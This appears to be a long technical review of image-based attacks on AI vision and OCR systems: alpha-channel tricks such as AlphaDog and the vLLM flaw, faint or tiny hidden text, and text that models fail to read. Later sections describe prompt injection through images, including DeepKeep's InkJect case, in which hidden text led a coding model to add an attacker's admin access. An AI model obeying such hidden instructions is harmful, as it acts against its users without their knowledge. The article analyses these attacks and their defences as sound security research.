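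They claim 100% success in every experiment, but one of their own results contradicts that. They gave 6,660 combined clips to Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos to written labels. It ranked the hidden clip's label first 71.56% of the time and in the top five 90.68% of the time. It ranked the visible clip's label first in only 0.06% of cases, so the visible clip had practically no influence. Much of the shortfall is probably due to Open-VCLIP's limited accuracy on ordinary clips, together with the reduced contrast and missing colour.

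Yi and colleagues also give three examples in which Gemini 2.0 Flash described the hidden video. They didn't test whether people notice anything, although a grey film at less than half brightness might well make viewers suspicious.

### Compositing before analysis

Flattening each upload is the obvious remedy. The model still receives three colour channels, so it needs no retraining or change in architecture, although Noever and McKee thought a fix would require both.

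vLLM, an open-source library for running large language models, including ones that accept images, already has a function that does this in a few lines, with white as the default background. It nevertheless left a gap. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026), a security advisory from June 2026, describes a flaw similar to AlphaDog in vLLM versions from 0.11.0 up to 0.23.0. PNG files can also record transparency without a fourth value for each pixel, in a separate part of the file called tRNS, which marks stored colours as transparent. vLLM composited files with a full alpha channel correctly but missed these.

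According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12491 vllm* (2026), only files with all four channels went through the compositing function. Other kinds of transparent PNG went through a general conversion that discards or alters the transparency. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* says this conversion turns a transparent entry in a file's colour palette into an actual colour, often black or white. NVD's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) lists a commercial product, Red Hat's AI Inference Server, as affected. GitLab rates the flaw medium severity, 4.8 out of 10. In July 2026 its page still said no solution was available, although it linked to a code change for the problem.

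The same advisory covers two more ways for a person and a model to receive different pictures from one file, neither of which compositing fixes. Cameras often store a photograph sideways, along with the rotation needed to display it upright, and vLLM did not apply that rotation. It also loaded only the first frame of animated files.

An attacker can also exploit the service's choice of background. vLLM uses white, which matches browsers, while Yi and colleagues recommend black for video because most players use it. Each colour matches only some viewing software. If a service composites the two example pixels on white, it gets a flat grey, but someone using Windows 10 Photos sees an edge between them. A moderation system could therefore pass a file as blank when its contents are visible to users whose software has a dark background. To prevent this, the website has to show users the flattened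 copy and keep them from downloading the original.

Xia and Chen point out that two people can also see different content in the same document if their programs display it against different backgrounds, and that someone could use this for financial fraud. This doesn't involve an image model, so changing the code that passes images to a model would not prevent it.

### Rejecting or flagging transparency

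A website that expects photographs could refuse any file with partly transparent pixels. Cameras generally produce opaque pictures, so honest users would lose little. The software should check the alpha values, not just look for an alpha channel, because many PNG files have one even though every pixel is opaque.

A rule against *partial* transparency would miss fully transparent pixels. The red test picture consists entirely of these, and a service that drops alpha receives it as solid red. The rule therefore has to cover every pixel with alpha below 1, but it then also flags logos, icons, product cut-outs and anything with a soft shadow. An online shop or a design website would have to accept these files, and staff soon ignore a rule that flags much of the ordinary traffic.

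Yi and colleagues suggest looking instead for transparency in unusual places, such as the middle of a video frame. They didn't test the idea, and a designer's logo may be transparent in the middle too.

### AlphaDog's own detector

Xia and Chen's more selective detector extracts the stored picture and composites the file on 256 backgrounds, one for each shade from black to white. It then compares the stored picture's histogram, a count of pixels at each brightness, with that of each composite. To hide the stored picture well on white, an attack needs dark stored values and lighter displayed ones, so the two histograms hardly overlap. The detector flags the file if the overlap falls below 5% for any background.

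The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 harmless PNG files from the internet and 1,000 attack images, and it classified all 2,000 correctly. They don't say how many of the harmless files contained any transparency. This is a serious omission because an opaque picture looks the same on all 256 backgrounds, so its histograms overlap completely and the detector can't flag it. If most of the harmless files were opaque, the test provides little evidence about how often the detector would wrongly flag harmless files with transparency.

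Some harmless transparent files would probably trigger the detector. For example, software may save a thin black line drawing on a transparent background with black stored under the transparent pixels too. The stored picture is then entirely black, while the picture displayed on a white background is almost entirely white. If the lines cover 4% of the area, the two histograms overlap by 4%, and the detector would treat the file as an attack.

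It could also miss real attacks. In the test's attack images, the hidden picture was the same size as the visible one. But AlphaDog can also alter a single grey area in a colour photograph, as Xia and Chen did with a road sign. If the sign fills a tenth of the picture, the rest is opaque and identical in the stored and displayed versions, so their histograms overlap by at least 90%, far above the 5% threshold. Checking the picture in small sections might help, but Xia and Chen report no such test.

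Xia and Chen argue that an attacker can't evade the detector by choosing pictures with overlapping histograms, because the hidden picture would then show through. This doesn't follow from their limits, which apply to each pixel separately, while a histogram ignores where the pixels are. On a white background, a stored 0.5 behind a displayed 0.9 is within the limit, and so is a stored 0.1 behind a displayed 0.5, yet the value 0.5 occurs in both pictures. Their argument is stronger when the hidden picture must also stay invisible in viewers with a grey background, which is harder to achieve, but an attacker who expects the victim to use a browser doesn't need that.

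Compositing is the better choice for most websites. It removes the discrepancy without anyone having to decide which files are malicious, provided that it covers every kind of transparency and that people get the same copy as the service. The detector is more useful for searching an existing collection, such as a training set, for files an attacker has already planted.

### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft have changed

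Xia and Chen informed all three companies before publication. They write that the replies indicated "proactive efforts" to address the problem and that Microsoft had selected AlphaDog as a candidate for a 2024 bug bounty award, a payment for reporting a security flaw. In October 2024, the University of Texas at San Antonio, where Chen taught and Xia had earned his doctorate, announced that the two were working with the companies on a fix (UTSA, 2024).

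Neither account describes a change to a product, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to have announced one since. This is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a provider can correct its loading code without telling anyone. If Cloud Vision already composited its input, Google had the least to change. A customer of any of these services can check how it now handles transparency by sending the transparent red picture in a single query.

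## How can a service read text that people do not notice?

Text hidden by a colour close to its background is still part of the visible picture, so compositing doesn't remove it. In their other 2021 experiment, Borkar and Chen wrote "Hello World" in such colours on 40 photographs. They report that in 36 of them (90%), people overlooked the words but Google Cloud Vision's OCR read them.

### The experiment

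The photographs came from Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two public collections of pictures sorted by object. Borkar and Chen found the colour of a region in each picture with a free website, then wrote words there with Photopea, a free online editor. They started with 15-pixel text that differed from the region by at least 10 in each of red, green and blue. If the service read the words, they reduced the size, the colour difference or both as far as they could while it still read them. If it didn't, they kept the size and increased the colour difference, as long as people still overlooked the text. In one picture, the service read the words correctly at 9 pixels but not at 8.

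As with the overlays, the success rate is the share of pictures for which at least one setting worked. It was 36 out of 40, or 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 77% to 96%.

Checking the unaltered pictures matters less here than in the gun test. A service is very unlikely to read "Hello World" in a photograph that doesn't contain the words, so a correct reading must come from the added text.

The choice of words may have helped the service, though. "Hello World" is a common phrase, and an OCR model that has learned which letters usually follow each other could fill in a blurred part of it more easily than part of a surname or an account number. Borkar and Chen tested only one service, and Google has since replaced its OCR models. They also don't say what went wrong in the other four pictures, where either the service failed to read the text or people noticed it.

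### Colour difference and contrast

Borkar and Chen describe how much the text stands out by adding up the differences in red, green and blue between the text and its background. For example, text of (100, 120, 200) on a background of (110, 130, 210) has an RGB difference of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. They list ten examples, with text of 9 to 15 pixels and RGB differences of 20 to 79. The table shows six of them, with a contrast ratio calculated from the colours.

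| Background | Text | Size | RGB difference | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (255, 255, 255) | (245, 245, 245) | 11 px | 30 | 1.09 |
| Grey-blue (126, 144, 162) | (120, 137, 155) | 9 px | 20 | 1.09 |
| Red (214, 44, 11) | (204, 34, 1) | 9 px | 30 | 1.11 |
| Very dark red (74, 0, 3) | (54, 0, 3) | 15 px | 20 | 1.12 |
| Dark blue (34, 73, 120) | (30, 63, 110) | 15 px | 24 | 1.15 |
| Pale grey (200, 202, 189) | (170, 182, 160) | 15 px | 79 | 1.28 |

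Web designers use the contrast ratio to check whether people can read their text. It depends on relative luminance, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula (W3C is the organisation that sets web standards):

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Each colour value v must first go through a correction, because the numbers in an image file aren't proportional to the light a screen gives off. For all but the darkest values, the correction is

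((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The contrast ratio is then (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), with the lighter colour on top. White has a luminance of 1. A value of 245 comes out at 0.913 in all three channels, so the text has a luminance of 0.913 and the ratio is

1.05 / 0.963 ≈ 1.09

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for normal text and 3 to 1 for large text. On a white page, grey text reaches 4.5 to 1 only if each of its RGB values is 118 or lower, a total difference from white of at least 411 across the three channels.

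The RGB difference is a poor guide to visibility because it weights the three colours equally. On a mid-grey background of 128, lowering green alone by 30 gives a contrast ratio of 1.34, while lowering blue alone by 30 gives 1.03. W3C deliberately leaves hue out of the contrast ratio, so a person may notice a bluish word even if it is about as bright as the grey around it.

Room lighting also affects whether people notice the text. The 0.05 in the formula allows for stray light on the screen, and on dark backgrounds it makes up most of the total. If it is left out, the dark red text in the table is 46% less luminous than its background, compared with 9% for the pale grey text on white. Someone with a good screen in a dark room might therefore see the red words easily.

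Borkar and Chen report that, in some cases, text of 15 pixels or less worked with a higher RGB difference, while larger text needed a smaller difference to stay hidden. Their ten examples don't show this trade-off. None has text above 15 pixels, and the largest difference, 79, occurs at that size. The smallest difference, 20, occurs at both 9 and 15 pixels. Research on human vision supports the trade-off better than these examples do.

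### What people can see

Text with a contrast ratio of 1.09 can still be visible, although this is far below W3C's minimum of 4.5. That minimum is meant to make reading practical for most people. W3C explains that it took the 3 to 1 minimum that older display standards set for people with normal sight and multiplied it by 1.5 to allow for moderately weak sight.

In *Psychophysics of Reading*, a review of their own experiments, Legge and Cheung (2004) report that reading speed hardly changes as text contrast falls from 100% to 10%. Below that it drops quickly, and people typically stop recognising letters at 1% to 2%. In an on-screen eye test from *Feasibility of a Web-Based Survey of Hallucinations and Assessment of Visual Function*, the score for normal vision corresponds to a similar limit of about 1.1%. The grey text on white has a contrast of 8.7% on this scale. In large letters it would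 be faint but legible to most people who looked straight at it.

The letters in the experiment were small, however. The size that matters for reading is the angle a letter covers at the eye, which in degrees is about 57.3 × height ÷ distance. According to *Does print size matter for reading?* (Legge and Bigelow, 2011), people need a lower-case x of about 0.2 degrees to read at full speed. The paper also cites measurements of 1,049 typefaces in which the x averaged 0.46 times the font size. On a screen with 96 pixels to the inch, viewed from 50 cm, the x would therefore cover 0.21 degrees in 15-pixel text, 0.15 in 11-pixel text and 0.13 in 9-pixel text. Only the largest size in Borkar and Chen's examples reaches the level for full-speed reading, and that level applies to high-contrast print.

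The letters look even smaller on a phone. One of Borkar and Chen's pictures is 648 pixels wide and contains 9-pixel text. If it fills a screen 6.5 cm across and the viewer holds the phone 40 cm away, a lowercase x covers about 0.06 degrees of the visual field. That is close to the limit of normal eyesight even for black letters on white. The viewer could zoom in to make the text several times larger.

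Smaller text also needs more contrast to be seen, a trade-off that Borkar and Chen describe. Kwon (2024) explains in *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function* that the eye has to gather enough contrast over the whole area of a letter before a person can see it. The contrast needed is inversely proportional to the area for very small targets, and to the square root of the area for larger ones. Text at 9 pixels covers 36% of the area of the same text at 15 pixels, so it needs between 1.7 and 2.8 times as much contrast.

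Finally, a person has to look near the text to notice it. Legge and Cheung found that readers recognise about ten letters around the point they are looking at, and fewer when the letters are faint or tiny. Someone looking at a photograph of a chair has no reason to inspect an apparently blank patch of wall beside it.

### What software can read

A program can tell a pixel value of 245 from 255 as exactly as it can tell 0 from 255. If it subtracts 245 from every pixel and multiplies the result by 25.5, the faint letters become black and the page stays white. Google doesn't publish whether its OCR does anything like this. A neural network doesn't need a separate step for it, because its calculations can amplify small differences. It also examines every part of the picture, including the blank wall.

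Software still needs enough pixels to form the letters. Legge and Cheung put the minimum for human reading at about 4 by 4 samples per letter. In a font of average proportions, a lower-case x is just over 4 pixels high in 9-pixel text and slightly under 4 in 8-pixel text. Google's OCR failed between those two sizes in the published example. It may have a similar limit, although one picture is weak evidence and a model's limit needn't match a person's.

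The background also matters. In a photograph of grass or gravel, neighbouring pixels often differ by far more than 10, which hides faint letters from both people and software. That could be why one example needed an RGB difference of 79, but Borkar and Chen don't explain it.

### Who were the "time-limited humans"?

Borkar and Chen say that the hidden text "evades the vision of time-limited humans". They don't say how many people looked at the pictures, for how long, on what screen, or whether anyone had asked them to look for text. They describe a test of Google's service, but no test of whether people notice the text.

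The phrase comes from earlier research with a much stricter procedure. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, seated 38 people 61 cm from a screen and showed them each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, each for 20 milliseconds, to interrupt further processing of the picture. The participants then pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

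The pictures contained noise that Elsayed and colleagues had designed to make image models confuse the two animals. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones. Any noise might cause more mistakes, so the researchers also tested the same noise turned upside down. The flipped noise caused fewer mistakes, which shows that the particular pattern mattered.

The finding depended on the short viewing time, and people generally weren't fooled when they had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues kept the display brief partly so that people would make enough mistakes on clean pictures for a small effect to show, and partly so that they would have no time to look around the picture.

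If Borkar and Chen's viewers also had 63 milliseconds, it would be no surprise that they missed a small word in a corner, and they might have missed it even if it had been black. If they had 30 seconds and someone had told them to look for text, 36 successes out of 40 would be impressive. A content moderator or a bank clerk works under conditions somewhere between these, so an employer can't use the 90% success rate to predict how often its staff would miss such text.

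Borkar and Chen may have checked the pictures for visible text themselves. Knowing where a word is makes it easier to see, so this would bias the result in the opposite direction from the gun test. But they also adjusted each picture until they judged the text hidden, so the settings would suit their own eyes and screens. People with sharper sight or a brighter screen might notice more.

### Text in exactly the background colour

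Borkar and Chen also claim an evasion rate of "near 100%" for text that neither people nor Google's OCR could read. These examples used an RGB difference of 0 and very small letters, with 5-pixel text in the one they illustrate.

On a plain background, this result is almost trivial. If someone types letters with RGB value (200, 200, 200) on a patch of the same color, the saved picture is identical to one without the text. The service is right to return nothing, because no OCR model could recover the words.

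The text may still leave a trace on a textured background, because letters in one flat colour replace the small variations underneath. A program could in principle find smooth patches in the shape of letters, but at 5 pixels it would have very few pixels to work with. Borkar and Chen don't report how many such pictures they tested or how many had textured backgrounds.

They still count these pictures as fooling both people and the service. The result also conflicts with one use they propose for hidden text, which is sending a secret message inside an innocent picture. The recipient would need the service, or another program, to read it.

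### Discarding text below a visibility threshold

A customer can have its software ignore words that people probably can't see. The software can use the box around each word to find where to measure contrast. For printed letters in an image, W3C recommends measuring the luminance of the letter and of the background right next to it, then calculating the ratio. For some letters, it recommends measuring two pixels in from the edge. That won't work for 9-pixel text, whose strokes are only about a pixel wide, so the software would have to use the pixel in each stroke that differs most from the background.

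A cut-off of 1.3 to 1 would remove all ten of Borkar and Chen's published examples, which have contrast ratios between 1.09 and 1.28. The accessibility limit of 4.5 to 1 would be too high, because a lot of genuine text fails it. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that checks the home pages of a million popular websites each year, found text below the guidelines' limits on 79.1% of them, and the average page had 29.6 instances. The share rose to 83.9% the following year, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026), a smaller audit of 240 leading websites, found that about four in ten combinations of text and background colour fell short.

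Those figures are for web pages, so they apply most directly to screenshots. They also don't show how much genuine text has a ratio below 1.3. The amount is surely far smaller, but faded receipts, pencil notes, embossed letters and pale watermarks could all be affected. W3C's limits were not meant for this purpose, and they exempt both words that appear incidentally in photographs and text that someone has deliberately made hard to see.

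A contrast cut-off also misses text that is hidden only by its size. Suppose a website receives a picture 4,000 pixels wide and displays it at 800. A word 11 pixels high shrinks to about 2 pixels, and people can't read it even in black. An OCR service that works from the original still receives the word at full size. The software should measure text size in the copy that people see, or send that copy to the service. The second option is simpler, but it loses genuine small print in scanned documents.

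Whether to discard faint words or only flag them depends on how the text will be used. A program that pays invoices shouldn't act on an amount that nobody can see. The choice is harder for a website that screens for abuse, because some users may notice a faint insult that most overlook. Flagging keeps the text but gives reviewers more to check.

### Showing reviewers the extracted text

If a person already checks the pictures, the software can show the extracted text beside each one and mark where the service found it. A reviewer who sees a picture of a blank wall with the words "Hello World" beside it will realise something is wrong. An enlarged view with stronger contrast would let the reviewer confirm that the letters are there.

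Showing a reviewer every word the service read keeps all genuine faint text, so it avoids the main drawback of a threshold, but it takes up the reviewer's time. A photograph of a shopping street may contain dozens of words from signs and posters, and a tired reviewer could easily skip the one that doesn't belong. Listing the faintest and smallest words first would help. The method doesn't work when software acts without a reviewer, as when a search engine indexes pictures or a program passes them to a vision-language model.

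### Reading a degraded copy as well

The software can also send the service a second, less detailed copy of the picture. Clearly visible words should appear in both results, while faint ones should be missing from the second.

Reducing the contrast may not be enough, because if the difference between text and background falls from 10 to 5, a program that stretches the contrast can restore it. The copy has to lose information permanently, and JPEG compression does that. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of standard patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding is coarse, the strength of weak patterns becomes zero.

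Grey letters 10 steps darker than a plain background can give any pattern in a block, other than its average brightness, a strength of at most 40. For black letters on white, the maximum is 1,020. If the software first cuts the contrast to a quarter, these limits fall to 10 and 255. Rounding in steps of more than 20 then removes the grey letters completely, while much of the black ones should survive.

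The same treatment would also remove some genuine text. Pale grey letters with a value of 225 on white have a contrast ratio of 1.31, just above the cut-off discussed earlier. After treatment, their patterns have a strength of at most 30, usually spread over several patterns, so many of the details would disappear. A second reading therefore has much the same drawback as a threshold and doubles the number of images sent to the service, but nobody has to measure one-pixel strokes.

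The calculation assumes a plain background. On a textured one, the background's patterns can make some of the letters survive the rounding. Borkar and Chen left defences to future work, so their results don't show how Google's OCR would handle such copies. A customer can test this by comparing the two readings on a sample of its own documents, including faded ones, and counting the genuine words missing from the second.

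## Do vision-language models see the same text as people?

Vision-language models can read some lettering that people overlook, as could the OCR service that Borkar and Chen tested in 2021. They also miss large words that nearly everyone can read. Because these models follow written instructions, hidden text can change what they do as well as what they report.

### Reading without a separate OCR step

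Unlike an OCR service, a vision-language model has no separate stage for finding the words in a picture. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, describe the usual design. Software cuts the picture into small square patches, which are 16 pixels wide in the Qwen3-VL models, so a picture of 640 by 480 pixels gives 1,200 of them. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a smaller network converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece. If I is the image and p is the user's request, the probability of an answer y is

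P(y | I, p) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | I, p, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each new piece of text the model writes depends on the image, the request and everything it has already written. After "Nutrition Facts", for example, the model is likely to write "Calories" even if that word is only a smudge in the picture. This helps the model read damaged text, but it can also produce words that aren't there. Tang and Shin found that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, inserted 1.83 extra words for every word present in blurred video frames.

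Companies use these models for documents and moderation partly because a model can read text and judge it in a single request. A customer can ask for the total on an invoice, or whether a profile photo advertises something forbidden, without writing software to interpret a list of words. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the test pictures for *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* from a working moderation system that uses such a model to review uploads.

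The models also read poor pictures better than OCR programs do. Tang and Shin scored the overlap between the words in a picture and the words a system returned, where 1 is a perfect match. On sharp video frames, Google's OCR scored 0.82 and their own small model, Hawkeye 4B, scored 0.89. When they included the blurred frames, Hawkeye 4B scored 0.73, while the free OCR programs EasyOCR and Tesseract scored 0.30 and 0.16. Hawkeye had an advantage because it was trained on similar footage, but GPT-6 Astra, a general model, also scored 0.72 on the full test set of frames and photographs.

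### Faint instructions on photographs

In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) printed short instructions on photographs and asked vision-language models an ordinary question about each one, such as what colour something was. Each instruction was to answer with an unrelated word, such as "sorry". The attack counted as successful only if the model's answer was exactly that word. No model gave that answer for the unaltered photographs, so the successes came from the printed text.

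The table shows how often seven open models answered "sorry" across 2,000 photographs.

| Model | Text at full opacity | Text at 25% opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-72B | 68.8% | 24.7% |
| Ovis2-16B | 39.0% | 18.4% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 25.1% | 5.1% |
| Ovis2-34B | 14.3% | 4.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Five other models almost never gave the word, even at full opacity. They may still have read it, because a model can read an instruction and answer the user's question instead. The percentages are therefore minimum reading rates. Cheng and colleagues also measured how often each model recognised the hidden text, but they published those rates only as a chart, without the exact numbers.

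Most people would easily read black text at 25% opacity on a plain white page, though they might miss it in a busy photograph. Its contrast ratio on white is about 1.8, compared with 1.09 to 1.28 for Borkar and Chen's hidden text.

Two other settings, near-black text (RGB 5, 5, 5) on black and near-white text (250, 250, 250) on white, were much fainter. Their contrast ratios are about 1.03 and 1.04, lower than in any of the ten examples published in 2021. In examples from Cheng and colleagues, the hidden words still affected the pictures that GPT-4 and Dreamina, ByteDance's image generator, made from images with such text. At the study's standard size of 20 points, someone looking straight at the near-white letters could perhaps make them out. Their luminance is 4.4% lower than the page's, which is above the lowest contrast at which people recognise letters.

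Small text reduced the success rate more than faint text did for some models. LLaVA-1.6-72B followed the instruction in 69% of pictures when the text was 20 points high, but in 2% when it was 8 points high. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rate fell from 91% to 52%.

### The smallest text a model can read

To find the smallest text that vision-language models can read reliably, Tang and Shin generated 50 pages of eye charts, whose letters shrink from line to line, and had the models transcribe them. Most of the 20 commercially hosted models still got at least 90% of the characters right at a height of about 5 pixels. The older ones needed larger letters, 6.3 pixels high for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, accuracy was 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 11% for GPT-5.

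The models therefore read text at least as small as the 9-pixel lettering that Google's OCR could read in 2021. If the heights refer to capital letters, which are usually about 70% as tall as the nominal font size, a height of 5 pixels corresponds to a font size of roughly 7 pixels.

People can also read letters this small if they look at them. A 5-pixel capital on a 96-pixel-per-inch screen, viewed from 50 cm, spans a visual angle of about 0.15 degrees, nearly twice the size of the smallest letters someone with normal sight can read. As with OCR, the model's advantage comes from receiving the full-size file and processing every part of it.

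In real scenes the limit was about four times higher. Volunteers filmed packaging, books and other objects while walking backwards, so the same words went from legible to illegible within one clip. Tang and Shin took the correct text from the close-up at the start and tested the models on 1,331 frames from 224 videos. Accuracy began to fall when the letters averaged about 20 pixels, but the models didn't stop reading at that size, so a moderator can't assume that a model will ignore all smaller text.

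The lower limit matters more for hidden text. Blur, poor focus and video compression had damaged the filmed words, but someone who adds text to a file with an image editor can keep it sharp. Both limits also apply to a single pass over the picture. Tang and Shin note that models do substantially better when they can zoom in and look again, which takes one to seven minutes per image.

### Words that people read and models miss

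İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, used a font that draws two letters in the same place, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading. In one picture, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". All six models they tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, read most of the outlined text, with scores from 80% to nearly 100%, but hardly any of the shaded text.

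Peng and colleagues collected real uploads, typically profile photos, in which someone had worked web addresses, contact details or slogans into the broad shapes of the image. A viewer could read the text by squinting or stepping back. When asked about some of these pictures, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the pictures contained no text.

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of Chinese four-character idioms and joined the parts into new shapes. They also split eight-letter English words such as "hardware" in half, coloured one half red and the other green, and laid one half over the other.

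| Study | Test items | Human readers and score | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| İncidelen and colleagues, shaded text | 300 images | 10 people, 96.3% exactly right | 0% to 1% for all six models |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,076 images | 6 people, 98.6 out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra 8.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Qwen3-VL-235B 24.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese | 100 idioms | 10 people, 100% | At most 5.2% exactly right (Claude Opus 4.1) |
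| Zhang and colleagues, English | 100 words | 10 people, 100% | At most 20% exactly right (GPT-5) |

The scores in the second row give credit for partly correct transcriptions. The other rows count only exact matches.

The gap is too wide for small samples to explain, but each comparison has its limits. İncidelen and colleagues gave people unlimited time, let them choose their viewing distance and told them to write down more than one text if they could. This is a generous test of human reading, and a moderator reviewing hundreds of uploads an hour might miss some of the shaded words. The models also had help in one condition, where they were told that there were two layers and that they should ignore the outlines. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then nearly always returned two texts, but the second was almost never right.

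Peng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but they built their collection to document pictures that models fail to read, so the scores don't measure what share of ordinary uploads would get past a model. About 96% of the pictures mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, and models may do better or worse on text in a single script. People also wrote the reference transcriptions, so the human score of 98.6 measures how well readers agreed with each other.

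The study by Zhang and colleagues is the weakest of the three as evidence about current models. The newest model it tested was GPT-5, from 2025. The more detailed English prompt described the two halves as "diagonally fused", although they lay on top of each other, so an accurate description might have raised the scores. Difficulty for the models also varied greatly from word to word. No model recognised "hardware", but 56% of attempts at "keyboard" succeeded, while the human readers found all the words equally easy.

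### Why squinting helps

A photograph contains fine detail, such as outlines and texture, and coarse structure, such as broad areas of light and dark. Squinting at a picture or shrinking it blurs the fine detail and leaves the coarse structure. When İncidelen and colleagues reduced their images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, the thin outlines vanished and neither people nor models could read them. With the outlines gone, the models transcribed between 94% and 100% of the shaded texts exactly, about as well as people.

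Peng and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. They trained simple classifiers on the output of its vision encoder and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored at least 0.96 at detecting whether a picture contained hidden text, but at most 0.72 at identifying Chinese characters and 0.61 at identifying Latin letters. The score for Chinese characters rose to 0.77 when the researchers used only the patches that lay on the character's strokes. The encoder therefore passes on some information about which character is hidden, but the patches that carry it are a small part of the picture.

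With the number of patches fixed at 64, blurring away fine detail raised the model's transcription score from 29 to 67. Changing the contrast helped much less. So fine texture seems to be the main obstacle, which is a different problem from the faint lettering of 2021.

Customers can't count on shrinking images to fix this, however. Reducing the uploads to 40 by 40 pixels raised Qwen3-VL-235B from 24 to 67 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 18 to 45, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 22 to 11 and GPT-6 Astra from 8 to 6. Other Claude and GPT models did very well on the shrunken images that İncidelen and colleagues used. Those images contained only two layers of lettering, whereas the uploads had text hidden in photographs and usually mixed two scripts.

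Training was more effective. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B using a second copy of the model, which also received a shrunken version of each training picture and the correct text. The trained model scored 89 on the uploads, up from 26.5, and needed only the original picture. Its score on a test of questions about documents fell from 96 to 93. Still, the result suggests that developers could fix much of this weakness through training.

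### When the text is an instruction

An OCR service returns text as data, so a false amount hidden in an invoice may mislead the customer's program but can't give the service a new task.

A vision-language model receives the user's request and the picture together. Both influence every word of its answer, and nothing in the formula for that answer designates only the request as an instruction. Developers train models to distinguish the two, but this isn't reliable. In a harmless example from NVIDIA, a model was given a photograph of a person wearing a T-shirt printed with a line of code. It treated the code as a programming request and wrote a "Hello, World" program.

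Cheng's experiment also compared whole instructions with single words. Models rarely answered "sorry" when the picture contained only that word, but they often did when it contained a sentence telling them to. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a single word gives a model no reason to answer with it, but it does suggest that the high success rates came from models following the sentence, not just from a stray word distracting them.

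A model can read an instruction in an image without following it, and whether it follows depends partly on what the instruction asks for. GPT-4o followed the printed instruction in 76.5% of pictures when the target word was "unknown" but in only 0.5% when it was "suicide". It is unlikely to have been that much worse at reading the second word. Cheng and colleagues also told the models to ignore any text in the image. For the word "sorry", this warning cut the rate at which GPT-4o followed the printed instruction from 60% to 12%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell only from 66.5% to 50%. Customers whose tasks require reading text in the image can't use this warning as it stands.

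Instructions in images can be less effective than typed ones. *Reading Between the Pixels* used 1,000 prompts from a safety benchmark to test how four models responded to harmful requests shown as images. Cisco, in what appears to be an account of the same experiment, reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 7.7% of the time with 20-pixel text in an image and 35.6% with typed text, compared with 16.4% and 46.6% for Claude. For the other two models, Mistral and Qwen3-VL, images worked nearly as well as typed text once the text was large enough to read. Because the text was not hidden, these results show how often models obey instructions in images, but not whether they read text that people overlook.

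The damage depends on what the model can do. A hidden instruction can make a model that only describes photographs give a wrong description. A model that can also read private files, send messages or change code could take a harmful action, and the user might see nothing unusual in the picture. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a demonstration in which a researcher hid a 300-word instruction for ChatGPT in tiny white text in a shared document. The user had only asked for a meeting summary. The danger is the same in this case, but it isn't evidence about vision, because software can extract the words in a document without processing an image of the page.

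### DeepKeep's claim about InkJect

DeepKeep, a company that sells security products for AI systems, announced in July 2026 that it had found a vulnerability of this kind, which it calls InkJect (DeepKeep, 2026). According to its press release, instructions hidden in images affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the company's example, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The project included an image with hidden text, and the model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker.

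DeepKeep says in its release that success rates varied between models, but it doesn't give the rates, the number of attempts it made or how often the models refused. Coverage such as IT-Online's repeats the announcement, and there appears to be no independent test. DeepKeep says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither seems to have replied in public.

The claim is plausible, because other researchers have shown that models can read faint text and follow instructions in images. It is less new than the release suggests. Cheng and colleagues cite several earlier papers on the subject, including work on medical images and on agents that operate computers, although DeepKeep writes that there is little more than one academic paper. In 2024, Noever and McKee used a file's transparency data to make ChatGPT follow an instruction that people couldn't see.

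DeepKeep also says that models which refused a typed attack accepted the same kind of instruction in an image. Cisco's figures for GPT-4o and Claude show the opposite pattern, but they aren't directly comparable because they concern direct requests for harmful content, whereas an image in a software project may look like part of the task. Without success rates for the same instruction as text and as an image, readers can't tell whether the image format made the models accept it.

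### Which OCR findings still apply

Borkar and Chen's basic finding also holds for vision-language models, which can read text that is too small or too faint for most people to notice. However, their 90% success rate doesn't apply to these models, because the minimum readable text size alone varies by model, from about 5 to more than 7 pixels.

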